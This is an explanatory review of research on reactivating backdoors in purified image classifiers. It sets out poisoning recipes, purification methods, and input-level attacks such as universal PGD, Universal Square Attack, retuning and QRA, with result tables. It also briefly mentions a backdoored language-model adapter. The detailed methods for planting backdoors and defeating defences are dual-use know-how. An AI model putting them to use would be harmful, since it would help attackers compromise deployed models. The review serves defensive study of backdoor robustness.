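# Reactivating Purified Backdoors Through the Input Alone

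## Backdoors, purification and attacks at inference time

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The network otherwise works as its users expect. When the trigger is present, an image classifier assigns the image to a class the attacker picked, called the target label, whatever the image shows. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for American road signs that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carries a small sticker. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

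Backdoors are a practical concern because many organisations download training data, adapt someone else's published model or pay an outside company to train their networks, and an attacker at any of these points can plant a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose it. In one set of handwritten-digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, yet they gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of images containing the trigger.

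To purify an existing model, the defender changes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that the trigger stops working. The attacker can respond with input-level reactivation, which leaves the purified model's weights unchanged and alters the input until the model outputs the target label again.

### From poisoned data to a model in use

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) divides the life of a backdoored model into four stages: poisoning, training, purification and use. A classifier from *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) can serve as an example. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

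To poison the training data, the attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard on the lower right corner of 5% of the images, about 2,500, and changes their labels to class 0, airplane. A network trained on the mixed data learns both to recognise objects and to classify images with the checkerboard as airplanes. (In some attacks the attacker also runs the training.) The resulting network classified 94.04% of clean test images correctly and 99.99% of test images with the checkerboard as airplanes. For a network without a backdoor, the figures were 95.07% and 0.57%.

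At the purification stage, the defender has the trained network and a small set of clean images (5% of the training set in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues), but usually doesn't know the trigger. After purification with one method, FST, the example network still classified 93.89% of clean images correctly and gave the target label to only 0.78% of triggered images. Once the network is in use, outsiders can submit images to it, and the attacker finds that the checkerboard trigger no longer works. Reactivation attacks take place at this last stage.

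Let x be a clean image, y its true label, x(ξ) the same image with the trigger ξ, and t the target label, where y ≠ t. At each stage, a model f behaves as follows.

| Model | Clean image | Image with the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | f(x) = y | f(x(ξ)) ≠ t |
| Backdoored model | f(x) = y | f(x(ξ)) = t |
| Purified model | f(x) = y | f(x(ξ)) ≠ t |

Zhu and colleagues define reactivation as finding a changed trigger ξ′ for which the purified model again outputs the target label, f(x(ξ′)) = t. Their condition on the purified model is fairly weak, because the model only has to stop assigning the target label to an image with the original trigger and may still give it another wrong label.

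No real model meets these conditions on every image, so researchers report two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the target label. A good purification method keeps clean accuracy high and brings ASR close to that of a clean model, although a model with a low ASR can still contain a backdoor that a modified trigger activates.

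That level differs between studies. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured an ASR of about 10% on clean CIFAR-10 models and treated it as random chance, whereas Min and colleagues measured less than 1%. The results probably differ because the first test set includes images from the target class, which make up a tenth of the total, and the second leaves them out. An ASR of 8% after purification may therefore count as a complete success in one paper and a partial failure in another.

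### Types of trigger

Five kinds of trigger recur in the experiments on reactivation:

- Patch (BadNets): Gu and colleagues overwrite a few pixels with a small fixed pattern. If m is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern, the triggered image is (1 − m)·x + m·p, pixel by pixel.
- Blended pattern (Blended): Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix a second image p faintly into the input, which gives (1 − α)·x + α·p. With α at 0.1, no pixel value moves by more than a tenth of its range.
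- Image warping (WaNet): Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly, so that existing pixels shift and no foreign content appears.
- Sample-specific noise (SSBA): Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, train an encoder network that hides a short string in each image as faint noise, different for every image.
- Sample-specific patterns (Input-Aware): Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator that draws a new pattern for each image, and train the classifier to disregard a pattern that belongs to another image.

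The classification is not entirely settled. Abad and colleagues count WaNet as sample-specific, but its designers apply one fixed distortion field to all images. The resulting pixel changes still depend on the image.

Li and colleagues argue that the defences of their time worked mostly because every poisoned image carried the same trigger, which a defender could find by looking for what those images had in common.

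### How purification methods work

The simplest approach, which is sometimes enough, is to fine-tune the suspect network by continuing its training on the defender's clean images. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), report that fine-tuning cut the ASR of a BadNets patch from 95.03% to 1.48%, but that of a blended trigger only from 99.92% to 96.11%. The methods below are attempts to do better.

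Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger pattern from the model itself. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues search, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that label. If one label needs an abnormally small patch, the defender concludes that this label is the backdoor's target, takes the patch as an estimate of the trigger and makes the network unlearn that trigger. According to *UNICORN* (2023), a trigger reconstruction framework, most methods of this kind build on Neural Cleanse, which assumes that the trigger is a static pattern in the pixels.

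Results only partly confirm that limitation. When Zhu and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to seven backdoors, the ASR of four, including the blended, WaNet and SSBA triggers, was exactly the same afterwards, which suggests that it found nothing to repair. But it reduced the ASR of Input-Aware, whose patterns differ from image to image, from 99.30% to 0.70%.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, a more recent reconstruction method. The defender first separates out the internal features that the network relies on for clean images, then trains a generator to produce likely triggers. The defender then fine-tunes the network on images that carry the generated triggers, paired with their true labels.

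Pruning removes parts of the network. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses the observation that the neurons behind a backdoor are more sensitive than others to adversarial perturbations. The defender searches for the most harmful perturbations, uses them to learn a mask over the neurons, and switches off the neurons it selects.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the backdoored network to match the attention maps of a second, clean network, called the teacher. These maps record where in the image a network's intermediate layers respond most strongly. Matching them should weaken responses specific to the trigger.

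Two other methods, i-BAU and SAU, use adversarial unlearning. According to Lin and colleagues, both treat the unknown trigger as an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes a network err. The defender computes such perturbations on clean images and then trains the network to resist them, expecting the real trigger to become less effective too.

FT-SAM and FST modify fine-tuning. FT-SAM adds sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update from the gradient at nearby weights where the error is larger. This favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. FST, or feature shift tuning, resets the final classification layer before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reset cuts the path from backdoor activations to the target label.

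Exact purification is an idealised benchmark for all of these. The defender knows the real trigger, adds it to training images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the network on them. Min and colleagues added the trigger to 10% of the tuning images and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They regard the procedure as impractical because a defender rarely has the trigger. Abad and colleagues test much the same procedure, which they call trigger-aware unlearning, and consider it realistic because a defender might reconstruct the trigger. But an approximate reconstruction gives a weaker guarantee than the real trigger, so the idealised version is still a useful benchmark.

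### Adversarial examples and perturbation bounds

Reactivation attacks take most of their technique from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a network to misclassify it, even if no one has tampered with the network. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, in contrast to backdoors, which someone has planted. An attacker who gets a purified model to output the target label may have revived the backdoor or merely found an ordinary adversarial example.

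The attacker can compute a separate change for each image, called a sample-specific perturbation, or a single change that works on many images, called a universal perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to compute an adversarial perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants the network f to give image x the label t, and allows no pixel value to change by more than ε. PGD searches within that limit for a perturbation δ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss L(f(x + δ), t), which is low when the network gives t a high probability.

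The attacker starts from the image, often with a little random noise, and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value has strayed further than ε from its original, the attacker moves it back to the limit, and also clips anything outside the valid range of 0 to 1. One round of the procedure is

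xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), t))),

where Π stands for the return to the permitted range. Abad and colleagues, who use a variant of this procedure, run 200 rounds with a step of 2/255.

The fractions arise because computers store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, and some state the bound as a decimal while others state it as a fraction of 255. The main experiments use the following bounds, shown here on a common scale.

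| Bound as stated | On the 0–1 scale | On the 0–255 scale | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 | Abad and colleagues, smallest bound |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 12.75 | Zhu and colleagues |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 16 | Min and colleagues; Abad and colleagues |
| 32/255 | 0.125 | 32 | Abad and colleagues, largest bound |

All four limit the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Zhu and colleagues also use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Their ℓ2 bound is 2, or 1 for attacks prepared on other models. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 2.8.

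The same perturbation bound can allow different total changes to an image. Zhu and colleagues measure the perturbation from an image that already carries the original trigger, so the distance from the clean image may be greater than 0.05. Abad and colleagues measure from the clean image, so their bound covers the whole change.

### What the attacker can see and what stays fixed

How an attacker computes a perturbation depends on their access to the purified model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights but not change them, which is enough to calculate gradients and run PGD directly. This case favours the attacker most, so it indicates how vulnerable a model is at worst.

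Query access is more restrictive. The attacker submits images and sees only the model's outputs, which are class scores in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Without gradients, the attacker has to try changes and keep those that move the scores in the desired direction. Zhu and colleagues allow up to 10,000 queries per image.

With transfer access, the attacker must prepare the attack on surrogate models and hope that it also works on the target. An attacker who planted the original backdoor is well placed to make these surrogates, because they can purify copies of the backdoored model with known defences. They can then look for a perturbation that works on all the copies.

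In each of the three cases, the attacker changes only the input and leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged. The attacker may still do a good deal of training elsewhere. Surrogate models need training, and Min and colleagues train a small separate network solely to produce perturbations. In the retuning attack, by contrast, an evaluator briefly fine-tunes the purified model on a few triggered examples to see whether the backdoor returns. Because this changes the model's weights, it can reveal what purification left behind, but it is not an input-level attack.

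## Searching for a modified trigger on the purified model

When the original trigger stops working on a purified model, the attacker can look for a slightly different trigger that still works. Earlier experiments on unpurified backdoored models suggest that such a trigger may exist, because a backdoor responds to a range of patterns similar to the one in the training data.

That range depends on how the trigger is changed. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers using a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the lower right corner, then altered the square in the test images. Moving it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. The researchers also varied the brightness of the grey pixels, which had a value of 128 on the 0–255 scale. ASR fell sharply as they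 lowered that value but did not change when they raised it.

A defender can exploit this sensitivity without changing the model. When Li, Zhai and colleagues flipped every test image before classification, the square's ASR fell from 100% to 1.1% on one network, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Flipping did not weaken a third type of backdoor, whose poisoned images keep their true labels (95.6% before, 95.7% after). An attacker can also counter such defences by randomly transforming the poisoned images before training, so that the backdoor still responds when the trigger has moved or changed size.

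Qi and colleagues later tried to strengthen the backdoor signal at inference time. Zhu and colleagues say that this work did not consider defences in depth and that the attack lacked generality. Their attack adapts the trigger to a model that a defender has already purified.

### The objective

The attacker adds a perturbation Δ to the original trigger ξ, so the new trigger is ξ′ = ξ + Δ. The perturbation is universal and covers the whole image, so if the original trigger is a small patch, the new one is that patch plus faint noise across the image.

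To find Δ, the attacker takes a set of triggered images, adds the same Δ to each, and minimises the total loss

Σ [ −log qₜ − λ · log(1 − r) ], subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The sum runs over the triggered images. For each image, qₜ is the probability the purified model gives to the target label t, and r is the highest probability it gives to any other label. The bound ρ limits the size of the perturbation in either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. The second term has weight λ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 1 throughout.

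The first term, −log qₜ, is the same cross-entropy loss as in ordinary adversarial attacks. The second term penalises the strongest competing label. A classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, so the attacker needs the target label to have a higher probability than every other label.

Suppose the model gives the target label a probability of 0.4 on two images. On the first, a rival label has 0.55, so the attack fails. On the second, no rival has more than 0.1, so it succeeds. The first term is 0.92 for both images. The second term is 0.80 for the failure and 0.11 for the success, which gives the attacker a stronger reason to work on the first image.

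With white-box access, the attacker can solve this problem with projected gradient descent. The procedure is almost the same as for a single image, except that the attacker adds up the gradients from all the triggered images before each step:

Δₙ₊₁ = Π(Δₙ − α · sign(Σ ∇L(x(ξ) + Δₙ))).

Here L is the loss for one image, and α and Π are defined as before. A step that helps on most images may hurt on a few, so the final perturbation is a compromise, but the attacker can use it on new images without further computation, like an ordinary trigger.

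An attacker could also ignore the original trigger and search for a universal perturbation from clean images. In their NeurIPS 2024 presentation, Zhu and colleagues report that starting from the original trigger makes it easier and faster to find a new one with a high ASR.

### Searching with queries alone

For query access, Zhu and colleagues adapt Square Attack, a random search method that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020 for attacking one image at a time. The adapted version, Universal Square Attack, looks for one perturbation that works on all the triggered images. It proceeds as follows:

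1. The attacker chooses an initial perturbation, adds it to every triggered image, submits the images and calculates the total loss from the model's scores.
2. The attacker picks the side length of a square, following the schedule of the original Square Attack, and draws a random change to the perturbation within a square of that size.
3. The attacker adds the changed perturbation to every triggered image and returns any stray pixel values to the permitted range, as in PGD.
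4. The attacker submits all the images again and recalculates the total loss. If the loss has fallen below the best value so far, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it.
5. The attacker returns to the second step, and stops when ASR on these images passes a chosen threshold or the queries run out.

The method needs the model's class scores because both terms of the loss depend on probabilities. If a service returns only the predicted label, the attacker can't calculate the loss and would need a different search method.

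Random search is also much less efficient than gradient descent. A gradient shows how to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, while a query shows only whether one random proposal helped. Useful proposals are even rarer when the same perturbation must work on many images.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, with settings from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Zhu and colleagues planted seven backdoors, each in a separate model, by poisoning 10% of the training images. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, Input-Aware, LF and Trojan. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger. In Trojan, the attacker computes a pattern that strongly activates chosen neurons.

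The researchers purified each model with six methods, producing 42 purified models. For each one, the attacker had 1,000 triggered images, equal to 2% of the training set, and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. The researchers measured ASR on test images. Before purification, the original triggers had a mean ASR of 98.26%.

The following table gives the ASR for each purification method, as a mean over the seven backdoors.

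| Purification method | Original trigger (%) | Modified trigger, white-box (%) | Modified trigger, queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| i-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Mean of all six | 16.98 | 93.92 | 59.93 |

With white-box access, the attacker reached an ASR above 85% on 41 of the 42 models. The exception was Input-Aware after i-BAU, at 21.78%.

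In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues report the same seven figures for the white-box attack on models purified with i-BAU and for a transfer attack on models purified with FT-SAM, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error. The transfer column is more likely to be wrong, because the query attack also did badly on Input-Aware after i-BAU (19.56%), which fits the low white-box figure.

Neural Cleanse inflates the averages because it had no effect on four of the backdoors (Blended, LF, SSBA and WaNet), probably because it failed to detect them. It calculates an anomaly index for the triggers it reconstructs, and a model counts as backdoored if the index is above 2. Some backdoors stay below that threshold, including the one in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), which did so on all three datasets tested. An attacker doesn't need to reactivate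 a backdoor that Neural Cleanse misses, because the original trigger still works.

Without those four models, the mean ASR after purification is 8.4%, about half the published figure. The modified triggers raise it to 93.3% with white-box access and 56.4% with queries. NAD also left some backdoors largely intact, so a stricter test counts only the 32 models on which purification reduced ASR to below 10%. Their mean rises from 2.3% to 92.1% with white-box access and 55.5% with queries. The failed purifications therefore inflate the published mean ASR after purification, but they account for little of the attack's success.

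The query attack sometimes reduced ASR. For LF after NAD, the original trigger worked on 75.47% of images, while the modified trigger worked on 17.01%. For Blended after NAD, ASR fell from 47.64% to 14.14%. ASR also fell on four other models, mostly by less.

This is surprising, since the attacker keeps only changes that lower the loss. The cause may be the initial perturbation, which the attacker adds before calculating the first loss. If it disrupts a trigger that still partly works, the search may never recover the lost effectiveness. An attacker could test the original trigger first and keep it wherever it did better, which would raise the mean query ASR from 59.9% to about 62.7%.

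### Differences between defences and backdoors

SAU and FST suppressed the original triggers most thoroughly, but neither prevented reactivation. White-box access raised the mean ASR from 2.09% to 91.48% for SAU and from 2.40% to 96.49% for FST. With query access, the attacker reached 43.23% for SAU and 55.27% for FST.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their results that SAU removes a significant part of the backdoor. The white-box figure suggests, more modestly, that a working perturbation usually still exists but is hard to find by random search. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that, in a later test on traffic signs, its own pruning method was slightly more susceptible to reactivation than SAU and about as vulnerable as FT-SAM. The attacker in that test had unlimited queries and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

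Zhu and colleagues attribute the query attack's weaker results on FST to the reset of the final layer. But much of the effect comes from a single backdoor, LF, on which the query attack reached only 1.16% after FST. The mean for the other six backdoors is 64.3%, higher than the corresponding means for NAD (60.2%) and i-BAU (57.8%). With so few models, it is hard to tell whether the reset layer gives any general protection against queries.

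ASR also varies between backdoors. The next table gives each backdoor's mean ASR over the five purification methods other than Neural Cleanse.

| Backdoor | Original trigger (%) | Modified trigger, white-box (%) | Modified trigger, queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| Blended | 18.4 | 99.4 | 68.7 |
| Input-Aware | 0.7 | 77.6 | 47.4 |
| LF | 20.4 | 97.0 | 41.2 |
| SSBA | 16.1 | 93.6 | 63.9 |
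| Trojan | 4.2 | 93.4 | 59.8 |
| WaNet | 0.7 | 95.7 | 75.0 |

The original trigger's ASR after purification poorly predicts how well an attacker can do with a modified trigger. All five methods brought WaNet's ASR below 1%, yet WaNet was the easiest backdoor to reactivate with queries. LF kept the highest ASR after purification and was the hardest to reactivate this way.

For Input-Aware, a perturbation that is the same for every image reached between 85% and 97% with white-box access after every purification method except i-BAU, even though the attack's original triggers are specific to each image.

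On BadNets, the modified trigger succeeded more often on five of the six purified models than the original trigger had on the backdoored model before purification (93.79%). The perturbation must therefore do more than make up for what purification removed. The same search also has considerable success on clean models, though less than on purified ones.

White-box success was lower outside the main setting. With another network, VGG19-BN, the mean ASR on purified CIFAR-10 models was 85.15% with white-box access and 51.04% with queries. The corresponding rates were 71.04% and 40.81% on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs and many more classes. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, they were 67.14% and 61.81%, so white-box access gave the attacker little advantage.

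### The size of the perturbation and the number of images

The white-box attack's success depends heavily on the perturbation bound. When Zhu and colleagues varied it, high success rates were difficult to achieve at small bounds, but ASR approached 100% for every purification method at large ones, in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. The figures near 100% are weak evidence that a backdoor has survived, and less informative than success at a small bound, because an attacker who may change an image enough can make almost any network misclassify it.

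Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of triggered images, using the Blended backdoor. With white-box access, more images improved the attack significantly, as expected, since a perturbation that works on many images is more likely to work on new ones. With query access, ASR stayed fairly stable. They think the main difficulty here is finding a good universal perturbation at all, especially one that has to work on many images.

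### What the attacker needs

The query attack tests each proposal with one query per triggered image, so a round with 1,000 images uses 1,000 queries. The limit of 10,000 queries per image allows 10,000 rounds, or 10 million queries in total. At 100 queries a second, the full search would take about 28 hours.

The attacker has to make these queries only once per purified model, and may need fewer if ASR reaches the threshold early. Using 100 images would lower the maximum to one million queries. The Blended results suggest that the attacker might lose little by using so few images, although the experiment covered only that backdoor. An operator who monitors traffic could still notice a million queries with nearly the same noise pattern.

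The attacker also needs a good deal of information:

- The original trigger. For SSBA and Input-Aware, this means the network that produces the trigger for each image.
- The target label, which appears in both terms of the loss.
- A supply of suitable images to which the attacker can add the trigger. The experiments used images from the poisoned training set.
- The purified model's weights, or its class scores for every query.

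The person who planted the backdoor already has the first two and usually the third. An outsider who only suspects that a model once had a backdoor doesn't have them, and so can't use this method directly. In the white-box and query versions, the attacker doesn't need to know which purification method or clean images the defender used.

The attacker must also be able to submit precise pixel values. Li, Zhai and colleagues point out that a camera's distance and angle change the location and appearance of a physical trigger, which can stop an ordinary backdoor from working. A perturbation of at most 0.05 per pixel value would probably be even harder to reproduce on a real object, so the high success rates apply to attackers who can send digital images directly to the model.

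## Perturbations computed separately for each image

An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image has more freedom than one who needs a single pattern that works on every image. Min and colleagues use separate perturbations in their Query-based Reactivation Attack (QRA). They fine-tune a copy of the purified model until the backdoor returns, then train a second network to produce perturbations that have the same effect on the unmodified purified model.

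### The retuning attack

The fine-tuning step is the retuning attack. For a CIFAR-10 model, the evaluator takes 1,000 images, a few of which carry the original trigger and the target label. The set includes five triggered images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, a label-consistent attack whose poisoned training images keep their true labels. The evaluator trains the purified model on this set for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The clean images are meant to preserve clean accuracy, which training on the triggered images alone would reduce.

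The test has to use so few triggered images that a clean model couldn't learn a backdoor from them. Then, if a purified model quickly gives the target label again, it probably still contained part of the backdoor. According to Min and colleagues, even ten BadNets images would significantly raise the attack success rate on a clean CIFAR-10 model.

They retuned ResNet-18 models with four backdoors, each purified with five methods (ANP, i-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF). Mean ASR rose from 1.9% to 91.1%. For Blended after FST, a single triggered image among the 1,000 raised ASR from 0.81% to 99.87%. After the same retuning, mean ASR was only 2.7% for clean models and 2.2% for exactly purified ones.

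Researchers now use similar tests on larger models. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised ASR from 0% to 100% for a purified language-model adapter (a small set of weights added to a base model). *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test with 10 to 500 examples.

### Turning a change of weights into a change of input

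Min and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker could retune a deployed model, so QRA is meant to achieve the same result through the input. The attacker prepares it as follows:

1. The attacker retunes a copy of the purified model, so that the copy gives the target label to triggered images again.
2. The attacker sets up a generator, a network that takes an image and produces a perturbation of the same size, with every value between −1 and 1.
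3. For each training image, the attacker scales the perturbation by the bound ε, adds it to the image and runs the result through the purified model. The attacker also runs the image through the retuned copy, without the perturbation.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to bring the two outputs closer together, and repeats the process over a set of clean and triggered images.

To use the attack, the attacker puts the original trigger on a new image, adds the generator's perturbation for that image and submits the result.

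Let Wₚ be the weights of the purified model, Wᵣ those of the retuned copy, and l(W; x) the class scores that a model with weights W gives to image x. The generator φ has weights θ. The first objective is

min over θ of the mean of S( l(Wᵣ; x), l(Wₚ; x + ε·φ(θ; x)) ).

S is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and equals zero when they match. If the retuned copy gives the target label a probability of 0.95 on a triggered image and the purified model gives it 0.02, the divergence is about 3.5, counting the other nine labels as one. A perturbation that raises the purified model's probability to 0.80 reduces the divergence to about 0.09.

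The retuned copy normally classifies the clean images in the training set correctly, so the generator learns perturbations for them that leave the purified model's output mostly unchanged.

Generators trained with this objective also fooled clean models. Min and colleagues suspect that the generator reconstructs the reactivated trigger inaccurately, and that the result works as an adversarial example on a clean model. This is fairly unsurprising given the formula. When the retuned copy gives nearly all its probability to the target label t, the KL divergence is close to −log qₜ, where qₜ is the purified model's probability for t. This is the usual loss in a targeted adversarial attack, and it is just as low for a perturbation that would mislead any network as for one that uses what remains of the backdoor.

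The second objective therefore adds a penalty:

min over θ of the mean of S( l(Wᵣ; x), l(Wₚ; x + ε·φ(θ; x)) ) + α · L( f(Wₑ; x + ε·φ(θ; x)), y ).

Here Wₑ are the weights of an exactly purified model, y is the image's true label and L is the cross-entropy loss. The new penalty term is large when the perturbation causes the exactly purified model to misclassify the image, so training favours perturbations that work on the purified model but leave the exactly purified model's prediction correct. The penalty can't exclude a perturbation that exploits an ordinary weakness found only in the purified model.

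An exactly purified model is used in place of a clean one, which the attacker may not have. But the researchers set the weight α (0.1 for LC and 0.2 for the other backdoors) to get a high ASR on purified models while reducing it on clean models. An attacker would still need a clean model to choose α the same way.

The generator is a three-layer fully connected network with 1,024 units in each internal layer, and it treats an image as a flat list of 3,072 numbers. Min and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs on 500 clean and 500 triggered images, at a constant learning rate of 0.1. They set ε to 16/255.

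That limit does not include the trigger. For Blended, the researchers mixed the trigger pattern into training images at a strength of 0.1 but used 0.2 at inference, which can change a pixel by up to a fifth of its range before the generator adds its perturbation.

### Results on purified models

In the main experiment, which used the same four backdoors and five purification methods, QRA raised the mean ASR on triggered images by 66.13 percentage points, from 1.9% with the original triggers to about 68%. This increase was roughly three quarters of the one retuning achieved.

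ASR stayed low when Min and colleagues added the generator's perturbations to clean images instead. They take this as evidence that the perturbations reactivate the backdoor without affecting ordinary images. But the objective rewards this difference, which weakens the evidence. The generator receives the whole image, including any trigger, so it could learn to produce a harmful perturbation only when the trigger is present. The attack would then depend on the trigger even if the purified model no longer responded to it. The researchers also report low success on clean models, and conclude that the perturbations are not typical adversarial ones.

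Supplementary tests cover BadNets and Blended at other poisoning rates and on two more networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The researchers report that QRA works there too, but they left out defences under which retuning had produced a low ASR. Retuning was much less reliable in some of these settings, with an ASR of only 0.82% for Blended after ANP with 1% poisoning, 17.94% for BadNets after i-BAU on ResNet-50, and 26.20% for Blended after BTI-DBF on DenseNet-161.

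The omission has a practical reason, since a generator can't learn to reproduce a backdoor that the retuned copy doesn't have. But it means the supplementary results show how well QRA works once retuning has succeeded. The success rate over all purified models in those settings would probably be lower.

A later study, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), includes such cases. It tests both attacks on CIFAR-10 models with ten backdoors, some of them designed to be hard to separate from the features of clean images. The table gives the mean ASR for four purification methods, including reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), and for exact purification.

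| Purification method | Original trigger (%) | After retuning (%) | QRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| ANP | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| RNP | 27.22 | 52.98 | 44.84 |
| SAU | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| Exact purification | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |

For the first four methods, QRA raised ASR by an average of 27.8 points, less than half the increase in the original study. One reason is that some backdoors had survived purification, so their ASR could not rise much further. The trigger of Narcissus, an attack that keeps the true labels of its poisoned images, still had an ASR of 97.52% after ANP.

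QRA also failed on some thoroughly purified models. For BadNets after ANP, it raised ASR from 0.60% to only 2.40%. Retuning reached only 3.60%, although Min and colleagues had reached 100% with the same backdoor and purification method. How well both attacks work evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers trained and purified each model.

The individual results support the view that QRA can do little where retuning fails. Of the 40 models purified with the first four methods, QRA had a lower ASR than retuning on 37, the same on one and a higher ASR on two. The gap was widest for SAU, at 32 points, compared with 6 to 12 for the others. SAU's adversarial training may make it harder to reproduce the effect of retuning the weights by changing only the input.

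Exact purification did well against both attacks on average, but it failed to stop retuning from restoring Refool, a backdoor whose trigger looks like a reflection. Retuning reached 70.80% on that model, while QRA reached only 4.30%. If Zhu, Wei and colleagues used the second objective, its penalty may partly explain the gap, because it discourages perturbations that fool an exactly purified model, which here is also the target.

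### What access the attack requires

In their abstract, Min and colleagues describe QRA as reactivating the backdoor by "merely querying purified models". Zhu, Wei and colleagues likewise present it as an attack for someone who can't see the model's parameters. These descriptions are accurate for the final stage, when the attacker already has a generator and needs only one query per image, but the preparation requires far more.

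| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Retune a copy of the purified model | The purified model's weights, the original trigger and about 1,000 images |
| Make an exactly purified model | The backdoored model's weights, the original trigger and correctly labelled images |
| Train the generator | Outputs from all three models, and gradients through the purified and exactly purified ones |
| Attack a new image | The generator, the original trigger and one query |

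The person who planted the backdoor can probably make the exactly purified model if they kept the backdoored network. The retuned copy is harder to make because the attacker, while not having to alter the deployed model, needs its weights to copy and retune it. Min and colleagues, who introduced the retuning attack, describe it as a white-box test.

An attacker might be able to avoid this requirement by using the original backdoored network instead of the retuned copy. The objective uses only the copy's outputs, and the original network also gives the target label to triggered images. Min and colleagues report no test of this.

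Training the generator would still be difficult, because it relies on gradients through the purified model. Min and colleagues report neither a number of queries nor a method for estimating gradients from queries, so they very likely used the model's weights directly. This can't be checked against their code, because they answered "No" to the NeurIPS checklist question about open access to data and code.

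An attacker could estimate the gradients by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes about 3,072 queries per image. With 1,000 images and 50 epochs, that comes to roughly 154 million queries. Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed Universal Square Attack at most 10 million. Other methods of estimating the gradients need fewer queries, but their estimates are noisier.

Another option is to train an imitation of the target model on the target's outputs, then train the generator against that imitation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) did this for ordinary adversarial examples in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, generators trained against a fixed imitation succeeded on 10.3% and 13.3% of images. The rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when the researchers kept querying the target and updating the imitation during training.

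A version of QRA that relies only on queries may therefore be possible, but it would be a different procedure with an unknown success rate. An imitation of the purified model might also miss the remaining backdoor, because the backdoor has little effect on the model's outputs until the attacker finds a suitable perturbation.

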